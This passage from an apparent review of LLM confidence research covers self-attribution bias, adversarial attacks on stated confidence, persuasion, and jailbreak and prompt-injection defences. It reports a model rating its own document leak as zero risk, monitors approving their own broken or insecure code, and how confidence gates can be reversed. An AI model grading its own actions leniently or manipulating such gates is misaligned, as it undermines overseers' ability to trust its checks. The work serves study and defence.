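Suppose the model is 80% confident and the adviser is 70% accurate. Disagreement should lower the model's confidence to 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63, and agreement should raise it to 0.56 / 0.62, or about 0.90. The model should keep its answer whenever its initial confidence is higher than the adviser's accuracy, as it is here. The calculation assumes that the adviser's mistakes are unrelated to the model's own, which is debatable because, according to the prompt, the adviser had trained on the same data.

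When Gemma 3 12B could not see its first answer, it responded almost correctly to agreement, raising its confidence by 1.10 times the ideal amount, but it overreacted to disagreement, lowering its confidence by 2.58 times the ideal amount. In the example, this would lower its confidence from 0.80 to about 0.37, and the model would switch answers. The larger Gemma 3 27B had ratios of 1.26 for agreement and 3.40 for disagreement, and GPT-4o had ratios of 1.08 and 2.44. When Gemma 3 12B could see its first answer, it still overreacted to disagreement by a factor of 2.0, after the researchers subtracted the boost from seeing the answer.

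The same pattern appears in the confidence levels at which the model switched. Advice that is 50% accurate is no better than chance and should not change an answer. Yet with its first answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B switched more often than not unless its confidence was above 0.77. When the adviser was 70% accurate, that threshold rose to 0.96, though it should have been 0.70.

A ratio can be misleading when the ideal change is tiny, so differences are useful too. The table shows the average of the model's final confidence in its first answer minus the Bayesian figure. Positive numbers mean overconfidence.

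| Model | No advice, answer hidden | No advice, answer shown | Disagreement, answer hidden | Disagreement, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.00 | +0.21 | −0.30 | +0.09 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.08 | +0.14 | −0.34 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4o | −0.15 | +0.14 | −0.31 | −0.25 |

Gemma 3 27B looks almost perfect in the last column only because two errors cancel out. Seeing its own answer made it too confident, and the disagreement made it too doubtful. For GPT-4o, the disagreement had the larger effect. When given opposing advice, it switched in 83.8% of trials if it could see its first answer, only slightly less than the 87.9% if it could not.

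Kumaran and colleagues' 2026 version of the study, in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, describes the two effects as competing mechanisms. They had argued in 2025 that a simple tendency to please cannot explain the results, since it would make models overreact to agreement as well. The overreaction to disagreement may also help explain why telling a model that its answer contained problems did so much damage in the 2024 experiments by Li and colleagues. Such a prompt is opposing advice with no stated accuracy.

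### Whose answer it seems to be

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the model kept its visible answer just by copying it. They asked it which of two numbers was even and put the wrong answer in its earlier turn. The model overturned this planted answer 74.5% of the time but changed its real answer only 8.8% of the time, so it was still responding to the question. They also tested whether the bias arose because text in the prompt outweighs facts the model has to recall. When they invented cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that all the evidence was in the same place, the bias was about as large as before.

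The bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model of similar size. The rate of changed answers was then 33.2% with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden.

Those results concern token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found a similar bias in stated confidence and in P(True). They took multiple-choice questions with four options and placed each option in turn either in the model's own reply or in the user's message. Then they asked how likely that option was to be right. Averaged over six open models, confidence was higher when the option was in the model's reply:

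| Measure | Rise in confidence, six open models | Rise in confidence, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.158 | 0.076 |
| Stated percentage | 0.181 | 0.112 |
| Phrase, such as "high" | 0.268 | 0.222 |

The models were not more confident in answers placed in the user's message, which suggests they were not mainly deferring to users. Expected calibration error (ECE) was also lower for those answers, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend moving an answer into the user's message before asking the model for its confidence in it.

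This trick may improve confidence less than the calibration scores suggest. Three of the four options are always wrong, so anything that lowers all of an overconfident model's figures will improve its ECE. The researchers did not report AUROC, which would show whether the lower figures were any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The wording also changed along with the position, from "your answer" to "the answer". The models were still overconfident. Their confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but the average totals for the three measures ranged from about 135% to 243% when the answer was in the user's message, and from 198% to 315% when it was in the model's own reply.

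### Rating one's own code and actions

A coding agent may write a change to a program and then decide whether to submit it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on decisions like this. The models included Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. The researchers compared three ways of asking for a rating:

- **Same turn.** The model writes the code and rates it in a single reply.
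- **Previous turn.** The code appears as the model's earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **Fresh context.** A new conversation starts with the code in the user's message.

The code itself did not change between formats, so a model's taste for its own style cannot explain a difference in its ratings.

In one test, the models fixed faults in real software projects, and the projects' test suites determined which fixes worked. Ratings in a fresh context separated working code from broken code almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. For the model's own code, AUROC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. The chance of ranking a broken fix above a working one rose from about 1 in 100 to between 8 and 11 in 100. Ratings rose more for broken code than for working code. Most studies find a far lower AUROC than 0.99 for confidence in answers, so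 the drop may be a different size on harder tasks.

In a second test, Khullar and colleagues hid comments in the projects that seemed to come from a maintainer and asked for insecure features. They kept only the cases where the model had complied, then asked the model whether to approve the change. In one setting, it was five times as likely to approve the code when it appeared as its own work.

In a simulated office where an agent could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but rated the same leak at 0 when it was the model's own action. Swings this large in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

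### Labels and longer reasoning

Khullar and colleagues put code in the user's message and told the model that it had written the code, that another model had, or nothing about its authorship. This made little difference to the ratings. Each model's average ratings usually differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale.

This seems to conflict with the result from Kumaran and colleagues, where a sentence about authorship removed the bias completely. But in their latitude experiment, the sentence said that the model had not written an answer it would otherwise have treated as its own. In the code experiment, the sentence attributed to the model something that the conversation presented as the user's. Such a sentence may remove the bias more easily than it creates it, though the tasks and models also differed.

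Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason longer before it rated risky code did not consistently reduce the bias either.

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) found a more encouraging result for reasoning models on a different task. Tsui planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, then checked whether the model still reached the right answer. The "blind spot" is the share of successful corrections lost when the error moves into the model's reply. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message and 28% in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5% for 14 open models without reasoning training, while reasoning models had a small blind spot or none.

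Tsui attributes this to training data. Ordinary training examples almost never show a writer noticing and correcting a mistake, while examples written by reasoning models do so constantly. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on about 5,300 reasoning examples cut its blind spot by 76%. Just adding the word "Wait" after the planted error cut the average blind spot by 89.3%. Every test item contains an error, so these figures don't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

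A reasoning model may be good at catching mistakes while it is still working but too lenient when it rates the finished product. Tsui measured the mistake-catching, and Khullar and colleagues measured the ratings.

### Thresholds set on other people's outputs

Developers often test a monitor on a fixed set of examples, because they can label the set once and reuse it. Most of the examples will come from people or other models. Khullar and colleagues found that such a test can miss the bias entirely. On code by another model, AUROC stayed at 0.99 even in the prompt formats that presented the code as the monitor's own. The format alone was not enough to produce the bias, and the model may somehow recognise what it really wrote.

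Suppose a developer tests a monitor on 100 broken fixes written by another model. The monitor rates 60 of them below 5, 35 at 5 or 6, and 5 at 7 or above. The developer approves anything rated at least 7, and so expects 5% of broken fixes to get through. If the monitor rates its own broken fixes two points higher, the ones it would have rated 5 or 6 also pass, and 40% get through.

Working fixes gained less than the two points that broken fixes gained, so raising the threshold to 9 to stop the same share of broken code would also reject more working code. The lower AUROC reflects this tradeoff, and temperature scaling cannot undo it.

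Fixed examples can sometimes reveal the bias, but they can also show the opposite. Models rated risky computer actions more leniently when the actions were presented as their own, even though somebody else had written the scenarios. But when ten models judged the harmfulness of essays they had not written, presenting the essays as their own made only three of them more lenient on average, and Gemma 3 27B became harsher by 2.4 points out of ten. A developer who wants a reliable threshold therefore has to set it on outputs the model itself produced, in the format the finished system will use.

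### Judging in a fresh context

The obvious remedy is to copy the answer into a new conversation and ask for the assessment there. Khullar and colleagues consider this a relatively easy way to avoid the failures they found. It takes more computation than a follow-up question, which can reuse computation the system has already stored for the conversation.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested fresh-context review directly, with a modest result. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, with five planted errors in each. The same model then looked for the errors under four conditions. The F1 score in the table combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real.

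| Review | Errors found | Reports that were real | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, text only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, with the original instructions | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

A review in a fresh session clearly beat a second review in the same session, but its lead over a single same-session review was not statistically significant. The first version of the paper had reported that lead as significant. It was no longer significant after Song excluded one run of same-session reviews, because most of that run's findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the results files. The fresh-session reviews were also in English and the others in Korean, so even the clearer result may partly reflect language. The best condition still missed nearly three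 quarters of the errors.

Starting a new conversation removes the signs of authorship, but the reviewer is still the same model with the same gaps in its knowledge. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for proving open mathematical problems, reports both difficulties. When the same session wrote and checked a proof, it tended to accept its own faulty argument. Moving the check to a separate call removed the shared text, but the model often overlooked subtle flaws in its own proofs. The developers eventually made the checking stage more independent.

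Lu and colleagues compared checkers that saw only the problem and the proposed solution, so the small gains from self-checking also came in a fresh context. When one model checked a different model's solutions, false acceptances became more common as the two models' solutions became more alike. Training for reasoning made Qwen models better at checking other families' answers, but it also made them wrongly accept their own more often.

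The benefit of checking also depends on the kind of question. Lu and colleagues found larger gains from checking on logic and mathematics than on factual recall. A completed Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, but checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as stating it, so a new conversation will not help if the model learned the fact wrongly.

Results for individual models vary. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematics, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own solutions. But it also approved 92.9% of its own correct work, compared with 85.1% of GPT-5's, so some of its leniency was justified. A different model is a better judge only if it is also good enough at the task. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three checkers compared, could not find the errors in the stronger models' solutions.

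Tsui's results give a rough estimate of how much a change of framing can help models catch natural mistakes, as opposed to planted ones. Models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of the errors they had made and left uncorrected when those errors were presented as somebody else's. It is unclear whether they lacked the knowledge to catch the rest or failed to use it.

Hiding authorship may also be harmful when the material under review argues for a wrong answer. Hiding Gemma 3 12B's first answer raised the rate at which it changed that answer after opposing advice from 39.2% to 85.0%. Its bias toward its own answer had been limiting its overreaction to disagreement. A reviewer in a fresh context has no earlier answer of its own to favor, so a developer who removes that bias should test whether the overreaction to disagreement gets worse.

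## Adversarial edits and persuasion against stated confidence

Kumaran and colleagues made their adviser disagree to measure a bias. Other researchers have acted as attackers, altering questions, adding text to prompts or arguing for false answers, and recorded the effect on the model's confidence. They mostly used ordinary questions about medicine, law and general knowledge, but someone could still gain from such an attack. For example, a lawyer might use a model to search old cases and read only those it rates as relevant with high confidence. An opponent who can alter the database could lower that confidence, causing the lawyer to miss relevant cases.

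### Edits that lower confidence

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, proposed that scenario and ran the first broad test of attacks on stated confidence. They mainly tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, with a smaller check on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. They took 200 questions each from MedMCQA (medical entrance exams), TruthfulQA and StrategyQA.

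They used two kinds of attack. One makes small edits, such as typos, synonyms or missing words, that keep the meaning roughly the same. The other adds text to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model, to lower its confidence on many questions at once. They asked for confidence in four ways:

- **Directly.** The model gives an answer and a confidence, with no reasoning.
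- **Step by step.** The model reasons first and states its confidence at the end.
- **Three runs.** The model reasons step by step three times. The researchers average the three figures and take the most common answer.
- **Every step rated.** The model gives a confidence for each step of its reasoning, and the researchers combine the figures.

The table shows how many percentage points each model's average confidence fell when the attack swapped, replaced or removed words in the question. Each figure is an average over the three question sets.

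| How the model gave its confidence | Llama-3-8B | GPT-3.5 | Llama-3-70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 9.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Step by step | 6.0 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| Three runs | 11.5 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| Every step rated | 13.7 | 13.1 | 11.3 | 10.8 |

The two simplest methods held up best. Direct answers had only one large loss, on StrategyQA, where Llama-3-8B's confidence fell from only 43.2% to 23.2%. On the other two datasets, its confidence fell by about 4 points. Rating every step did worst for all four models. It also produced much lower initial confidence, and Obadinma and Zhu found that low-confidence set-ups were generally more vulnerable.

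The losses for three runs may partly be noise. The runs are random, so the figure changes between attempts, and an attacker who tries many edits will find some lower figures by luck.

Adversarial edits to the question still lowered the model's confidence when it was asked to state it in a separate step and not told that the answer was its own. On TruthfulQA, the same edits lowered Llama-3-8B's confidence from 78.6% to 60.9% with a separate step, and from 87.1% to 83.1% when it gave its answer and confidence together. Presumably the model could still read the altered question in the second step.

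Changes to the system prompt could lower confidence further. Added text lowered Llama-3-8B's average confidence by 29.5 points on TruthfulQA with step-by-step reasoning, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of 30%. Small edits to the system prompt's wording lowered the same model's average confidence from 92.4% to 51.8% on StrategyQA. The effect of added text varied between models. Averaged over all settings, the text that most affected Llama-3-8B lowered its confidence by 10.3 points but lowered GPT-3.5's by only 1.6. A more natural-sounding version lowered their confidence by 3.4 and 6.7 points, respectively.

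### What the changed answers mean

Obadinma and Zhu also report that their attacks changed up to 100% of the answers that had been right. But that figure comes from Llama-3-8B, mainly on TruthfulQA with step-by-step reasoning, where the reported percentages imply that only 7 of the 200 original answers were right. The same model got about 126 right when it answered the same questions directly. This gap suggests that the scoring program often failed to find the answer in the longer replies, a problem that Chen and colleagues later found in tests of self-correction. An unreadable reply could also count as a changed answer, although Obadinma and Zhu describe such replies as rare.

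Their control supports the same conclusion. Llama-3-8B changed 45.2% of its correct answers when they added random words about confidence to the system prompt, and 55.9% when they added text chosen to lower its confidence. For GPT-3.5, the shares were 5.9% and 6.9%. Most of these changes would therefore have happened with almost any extra words.

Changing an answer can also correct it. StrategyQA questions have only two options, so a wrong answer that changes becomes right. With step-by-step reasoning, the edits changed 82 of Llama-3-8B's 92 wrong answers on StrategyQA and 31 of its 108 right ones. If all the new answers were readable, the attack raised the model's accuracy from 54% to nearly 80%.

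Some of the small falls in confidence in the table may occur because stated confidence responds weakly to any change, not because the model is robust. When Obadinma and Zhu removed words from the questions one after another, the answers changed more and more often, but average confidence stayed within 15 points of its original level even with most of the question gone. A model given so little of the question should lose nearly all its confidence.

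### Why common defences did not help

The defences that Obadinma and Zhu tested come from work on jailbreaks. One paraphrases the prompt, another makes small random changes to it, and two are filters designed to detect and block the attack. The first two are meant to break attacks that depend on exact wording, but they also disturb the stated confidence they are meant to protect, because it depends on exact wording too.

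On MedMCQA with step-by-step reasoning, the natural-sounding attack lowered Llama-3-8B's average confidence by 0.4 points. The random changes lowered it by 11.4 points even without an attack. Paraphrasing could also strengthen an attack. With direct answers on the same questions, the attack alone lowered average confidence by 0.9 points, but paraphrasing the attacked prompts left it 34.5 points below its original level. The filters let most of the attacked prompts through, probably because the added text reads like ordinary prose.

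### Raising confidence

An attacker who wants a wrong answer to pass a confidence gate needs the model to state high confidence, and Obadinma and Zhu did not attack in that direction. They argue that such attacks are possible but can't shift confidence as much, because models already state high figures. Consistent with this, in one of their side tests, an instruction in the question to give a low figure cut average confidence by 16 to 63 points, depending on the model and method, while an instruction to give a high figure raised it by only 1 to 11. The small models that *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes leave even less room for an increase, because they state near-maximum confidence almost every time.

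An attacker can defeat a confidence gate by raising only the few low figures that belong to wrong answers, which would hardly change the average. Often the attacker doesn't need to raise confidence at all, because an attack aimed only at accuracy can produce confident mistakes. Obadinma and Zhu also tested the models on film reviews that other researchers had altered to make models misjudge them. With direct answers, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 100% to 86.3%, but its confidence fell only from 92.7% to 90.4%.

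*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) attacks seven measures of confidence in four models that read images, and reports both successful attacks and negative results. In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) showed with four open models that an attacker who can train a model can also corrupt its confidence as measured by token probabilities, without changing its answers.

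### Persuasion over several rounds

An attacker can also argue for the wrong answer without editing the question. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, from January 2026, tested six models on 1,236 yes/no questions about general knowledge, medical research and whether social media posts were hateful. The researchers kept only questions that GPT-4o had answered with at least 95% confidence. A persuader then repeated a false claim, or backed it with invented evidence, credentials or emotional appeals, for up to four rounds. After each round, the researchers asked the original question again without adding this check to the conversation.

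In half of the experiment, the model also had to rate its confidence from 0 to 5. People who state an attitude repeatedly tend to hold it more firmly, so the researchers thought that asking for ratings might help the model resist persuasion. Instead, resistance fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and question set. The table shows results for three of the models when the persuader used no additional tactics. Each cell gives the percentage of answers that the model kept through all four rounds, first without and then with a request for confidence.

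| Model | General knowledge | Medical research | Hateful posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0 / 82.9 | 42.9 / 43.3 | 88.2 / 62.4 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 57.9 / 52.9 | 28.8 / 25.1 | 61.1 / 4.9 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 4.3 / 7.0 | 1.5 / 4.5 | 4.7 / 19.1 |

Most of the exceptions came from two weak models, Llama 3.2-3B and Mistral 7B, whose resistance was already so low on most of the questions that it could not fall much. Some tactics made the effect much larger. When the system prompt also gave GPT-4o-mini a confirmation bias, asking for confidence cut its resistance on general knowledge from 85.3% to 36.1%. The researchers suggest that stating a figure may bring out hidden doubts, or that the extra task may make it harder to hold a position, but they did not test either explanation.

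Larger models were not always more resistant. Without the request for confidence, Qwen 2.5-7B kept an average of 49.3% of its answers across the three sets, while the ten times larger Qwen 2.5-72B kept 32.5%.

Initial confidence partly predicted which answers would fall. In four of the six models, answers that survived had started with higher average confidence than answers that fell in the first round (4.56 versus 4.20 for GPT-4o-mini, and 4.63 versus 4.10 for Qwen 2.5-72B). Llama 3.2-3B and Qwen 2.5-7B showed the opposite. Qwen 2.5-7B's surviving answers had started at an average of 2.85 and the first to fall at 4.01, so a gate based on its initial confidence would have chosen the wrong ones to protect.

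Confidence also tended to decline from round to round before an answer changed, which the researchers see as a possible early warning. But 62% of the changes came in the first round, when there was no earlier decline to detect.

A simple instruction to keep correct answers despite persuasion helped some models a lot. On a sample of questions where persuasion had worked before, it raised GPT-4o-mini's resistance from 60.1% to 95.0%, but Llama 3.3-70B's only from 13.1% to 39.2%. However, because the persuader in these tests was always wrong, a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score, even though it would also ignore every valid correction.

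### One false claim from an expert

In these experiments, confidence generally fell before the answer changed, but Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025), in *PARROT*, found models that became more confident as their answers became wrong. They gave 22 models two versions of 1,302 multiple-choice questions in 13 subjects. The second version ended with a statement from a supposed expert, such as a physician for a medical question, confidently backing a wrong option. They calculated confidence from the token probabilities of the four option letters, not from figures the models stated.

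In the table, the follow rate is the share of questions on which the model gave the expert's wrong answer. The last two columns show the average change in confidence in the right option and in the expert's option. Celebi and colleagues had no usable confidence data for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and their figures for GPT-5 are incomplete.

| Model | Accuracy, no claim | Accuracy, false claim | Follow rate | Right option | Expert's option |
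|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-1.5B | 44.0% | 3.5% | 94.0% | −0.33 | +0.65 |
| GPT-4 | 72.1% | 18.4% | 80.3% | −0.51 | +0.69 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 80.6% | 50.2% | 44.0% | −0.17 | +0.31 |
| GPT-4o | 76.0% | 70.5% | 16.1% | −0.05 | +0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.4% | 83.3% | 10.8% | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 76.0% | 10.2% | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5 | 92.2% | 92.5% | 3.6% | – | – |

GPT-4, a model from 2023, replaced its correct answer with the expert's wrong one on 698 questions, more than half the test. Its confidence averaged 94.8% in the wrong answers it adopted and 86.9% in its correct answers. A filter that accepted only answers with at least 90% confidence would therefore tend to reject the correct answers and accept the expert's wrong ones. An expert's opinion justifies some doubt, but GPT-4 gave it far too much weight, as other models did with disagreement in Kumaran and colleagues'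 tests.

GPT-4.1 was about as accurate as GPT-4 on the plain questions, but the expert's claims hardly changed its answers, so knowing the answers does not explain the difference between the two models. GPT-5 was more robust than its follow rate suggests. It gave the expert's answer on 47 questions, but it had chosen the same answer on 35 of them without the claim. It followed claims most often on miscellaneous facts about the world, at 9%, compared with 98% for GPT-4.

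The newest models in the test were among the most resistant, which suggests that developers have reduced this weakness. But the attack was only a single sentence, and a determined attacker could keep arguing and adapt to the model's replies.

### What a reversal does to a gate

None of these experiments measured how an attack affects a gate that decides which answers to revise, but the gate formula shows what could happen. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, with 80% of first answers right, a repair rate of 0.4 and a damage rate of 0.1, a gate with T = 0.7 and F = 0.2 raised accuracy by 4 percentage points.

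Suppose an attacker leaves the answers alone but changes the confidence figures so that T is 0.2 and F is 0.7. The gain becomes

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.016 − 0.056 = −0.04

The gate now sends 40 wrong answers and 560 right ones for revision. Revision corrects 16 of the wrong answers but makes 56 of the right ones wrong, so accuracy falls by 4 points. The system also runs 600 revisions instead of 300.

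An attacker who pushes every confidence figure below the threshold does less harm, because the system then revises everything and, with these numbers, the repairs and the damage cancel out. Pushing every figure above the threshold also brings the gain to zero, because the system keeps all its first answers. To cause a loss in this example, the attacker has to make the gate select right answers for revision more often than wrong ones. Average confidence can't show whether that has happened, because it can be the same whether right answers get higher or lower confidence than wrong ones.

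If people reviewed the stopped answers instead, the reversed gate would not damage any correct ones. But the reviewers would have to read 600 answers to find 40 mistakes, and the other 160 mistakes would pass with high confidence.

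## Confidence in safety judgements under jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a safety check, confidence means the chance that a request, a reply or a passage in a document is harmful, rather than the chance that an answer is right, as it does for ordinary questions. An attacker tries to get harmful content accepted. Language models can judge whether their own inputs and outputs are harmful, and such checks have stopped many known attacks. But most of these checks act on a verdict with no confidence figure attached, so their success does not show that a calibrated figure would add anything.

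### A second look at the request or the reply

Brown, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*, added a second language model, sometimes a copy of the chatbot's own, as an evaluator. It classified the user's request, the chatbot's reply or both as harmful or not. If it classified them as harmful, the system refused.

The attack added automatically tuned text to 100 harmful requests to make the chatbot comply. Without the evaluator, it succeeded on 45% of requests to Llama-2 and 95% of requests to Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot from 2023. With the evaluator, the success rate fell to nearly zero for every pairing of chatbot and evaluator.

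The table shows how often evaluators that saw only the request wrongly rejected a harmless one.

| Evaluator | Harmless request | With untuned filler text added | With the attack text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| Llama-3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | 2% | 91% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 68% |

Plain harmless requests nearly always passed, but most harmless requests with the attack text added did not. The evaluators may therefore have reacted partly to the strange text, not only to harm in the request. If so, an attack written in ordinary prose would be harder for them to spot.

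Protection also weakened when the researchers tuned the added text to mislead both the chatbot and the evaluator. In one version with Vicuna in both roles, the attack succeeded 59% of the time when the evaluator was given only the request, and 49% when it was given the reply too. With GPT-4 as the evaluator, the attack succeeded between 1% and 10% of the time. All these rates are below the 95% for undefended Vicuna, so the check still helped. The rates may overstate real harm, because the researchers counted any reply without refusal words as a success.

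### Checking a reply while the model writes it

Phan, Li and Lei (2025), in *Think Twice, Generate Once*, moved the check into the writing of the reply. Their method, Progressive Self-Reflection, pauses the model every 32 tokens and adds a sentence about whether the text so far is harmless or harmful, stopping just before the deciding word. The system then compares the model's probabilities for the two words. Written as a single score, the comparison is

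harm score = P("harmful") / (P("harmful") + P("harmless"))

If the score is above 0.5, the system deletes the text back to the last point that passed and tries again or refuses. Otherwise, it removes the added sentence and the model continues.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded without the checks and with checks up to the end of the reply.

| Requests | Llama-3.1-8B, no checks | With checks | Qwen2.5-7B, no checks | With checks |
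|---|---|---|---|---|
| A standard set of harmful requests | 77.5% | 5.9% | 44.4% | 3.2% |
| Harmful requests with tuned text added | 73.9% | 15.8% | 43.5% | 3.4% |
| Harmful requests disguised as code | 96.4% | 60.5% | 93.3% | 30.2% |
| Harmful requests disguised as language games | 88.6% | 46.2% | 95.8% | 84.8% |

The checks worked well on the first two kinds of request and much less well on the disguised ones. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the method can catch only what the model itself recognises as harmful.

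The measure of harm to ordinary users was accuracy on standard tests, which hardly changed. Llama's score on school mathematics, for example, went from 79.8% to 80.7%. This is weak evidence about wrongful refusals, because a safety check is unlikely to flag school mathematics as harmful. Harmless questions about poisons or burglary would be a harder test.

The harm score is a form of token-probability confidence, but the system only checks whether it is above 0.5. Temperature scaling never changes which word is more probable, so it would not change any decisions. The size of the score would matter only if the developer moved the threshold, for instance to stop any reply with a score above 0.3.

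### When the planted text is part of the conversation

When a model checks itself during an attack, it may reread the attacker's text. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) studied agents whose prompts or tools contained planted material, such as a false fact or an order to always recommend one programming language. One defence was a prompt telling the model to verify, before replying, that its answer did not adopt any injected preference or instruction. The table shows how often the replies followed the planted material.

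| Model | Runs per condition | No check | Check in the same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 75% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20 | 70% | 80% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 20 | 100% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20 | 100% | 55% |

The check made no difference for GPT-4o-mini and seemed to make Claude Sonnet 4 worse, though Claude's rise was only two runs out of 20, which could easily be chance. The GPT-4o-mini result is also weaker evidence than 100 runs would normally provide, because the runs covered only four scenarios. The rates under seven conditions were nearly all 25%, 50% or 75%, as if all the runs of a scenario succeeded or failed together. The table does show that the same instruction can have very different effects on different models.

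Checks in a clean conversation were more consistent. In a separate test of eight models, Wang found that these checks reduced contamination by 20% to 79%, with a median of 36.5%. This fits the finding that models rate their own code more accurately in a fresh context. But between 15% and 50% of replies still followed the planted material. A planted preference, such as an order to recommend Python, may be especially hard to detect because a model can't check it against its existing knowledge, as it can with a false fact.

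Google DeepMind included self-reflection among the defences it tested on Gemini. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe a user who asks for a summary of recent emails, one of which contains an attacker's instructions to send private information elsewhere. The attack succeeds if the model issues a command to send it. Models that were better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack. Many defences did well against a fixed set of attacks but failed after small changes to those attacks. Success rates against a fixed set of attacks, such as those for Progressive Self-Reflection, are therefore likely to overstate the protection against an attacker who knows about the defence.

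### Calibration of guard models

Many developers use a guard model, a language model trained to label requests or replies as safe or unsafe, instead of relying on the chatbot's own judgement. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 datasets, calculating confidence from the relative probabilities of the two labels. Average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14.4% to 28.5% on requests and from 11.4% to 28.0% on replies, and several models gave most of their verdicts a confidence above 90%.

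Calibration also depended on which chatbot wrote the reply. Llama-Guard, Meta's guard model, had an ECE of 10.5% on replies from Llama-2 and 49.4% on replies from another open model, Solar. A correction fitted to one chatbot's replies may therefore be wrong for another's.

On a set of jailbreaks, the guard model WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% for requests, so it caught most attacks with few false alarms. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 34.9%, which Liu and colleagues present as a warning about reliability. But an F1 score that high requires at least 86% of the verdicts to be right, so overconfidence can explain at most about 13 points of the ECE. If both figures come from the same verdicts, WildGuard must have been mainly underconfident. A gate that sends low-confidence verdicts to a reviewer would then send many correct ones, which wastes effort but doesn't let attacks through.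 ECE alone doesn't show whether a guard model is overconfident or underconfident.

Temperature scaling was the better remedy for replies, while contextual calibration, which corrects a model's general leaning toward one label, worked better for requests.

### Confident mistakes about what an attacker wants

In a long jailbreak, an attacker may spread a harmful goal over several messages that each look innocent. In *ObjexMT*, Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025) gave six models 2,817 such conversations. Each model had to state the attacker's goal in one sentence and give its confidence from 0 to 1. GPT-4.1 then scored how closely the sentence matched the known goal. The researchers had set the pass mark using 300 examples judged by people.

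| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Wrong at 0.90 or above | Wrong at 0.95 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 61.2% | 0.259 | 29.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.3% | 0.206 | 14.9% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 59.9% | 0.279 | 32.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.2% | 0.362 | 41.4% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.0% | 0.384 | 37.2% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 47.4% | 0.417 | 47.7% | 39.7% |

Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were about equally accurate, but Kimi was wrong twice as often as Claude when confidence was at least 0.90, so Claude's confidence was more useful. Qwen's high confidence was nearly useless, since Qwen was wrong 47.7% of the time at 0.90 or above, compared with 52.6% overall.

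The true error rates may be somewhat higher, because people accepted only about 82% of the answers that reached the pass mark in the 300 examples. The error rates also don't measure how often a model would miss an attack, because it can recognise that a conversation is harmful without identifying the exact goal.

Averaged over the models, accuracy was 80.9% on jailbreaks written by people and 24.3% on a program-generated set. A confidence threshold chosen on the first set could fail badly on the second. Kim and colleagues still recommend gating on confidence when the goal is not explicit, with human oversight where the stakes are high.

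### Predicting harm from the first few tokens

When a chatbot has written only ten tokens, the same opening can lead to a refusal or to harmful instructions. A probability suits this situation better than a verdict. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, trained a separate guard model to estimate it. For each opening, they had the chatbot continue the reply 16 times, and an automatic judge labelled each continuation safe or unsafe. The training target was

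risk = unsafe continuations / 16

The guard model takes the request and the chatbot's probabilities for its 50 most likely tokens at each step, so it has information about likely alternatives as well as the words in the reply. If the estimated risk is too high, the system stops the reply.

The table shows results with Qwen3-8B as the chatbot. The last column is the average success of six jailbreak methods on 100 harmful requests. The calibration figures come from a different set of requests.

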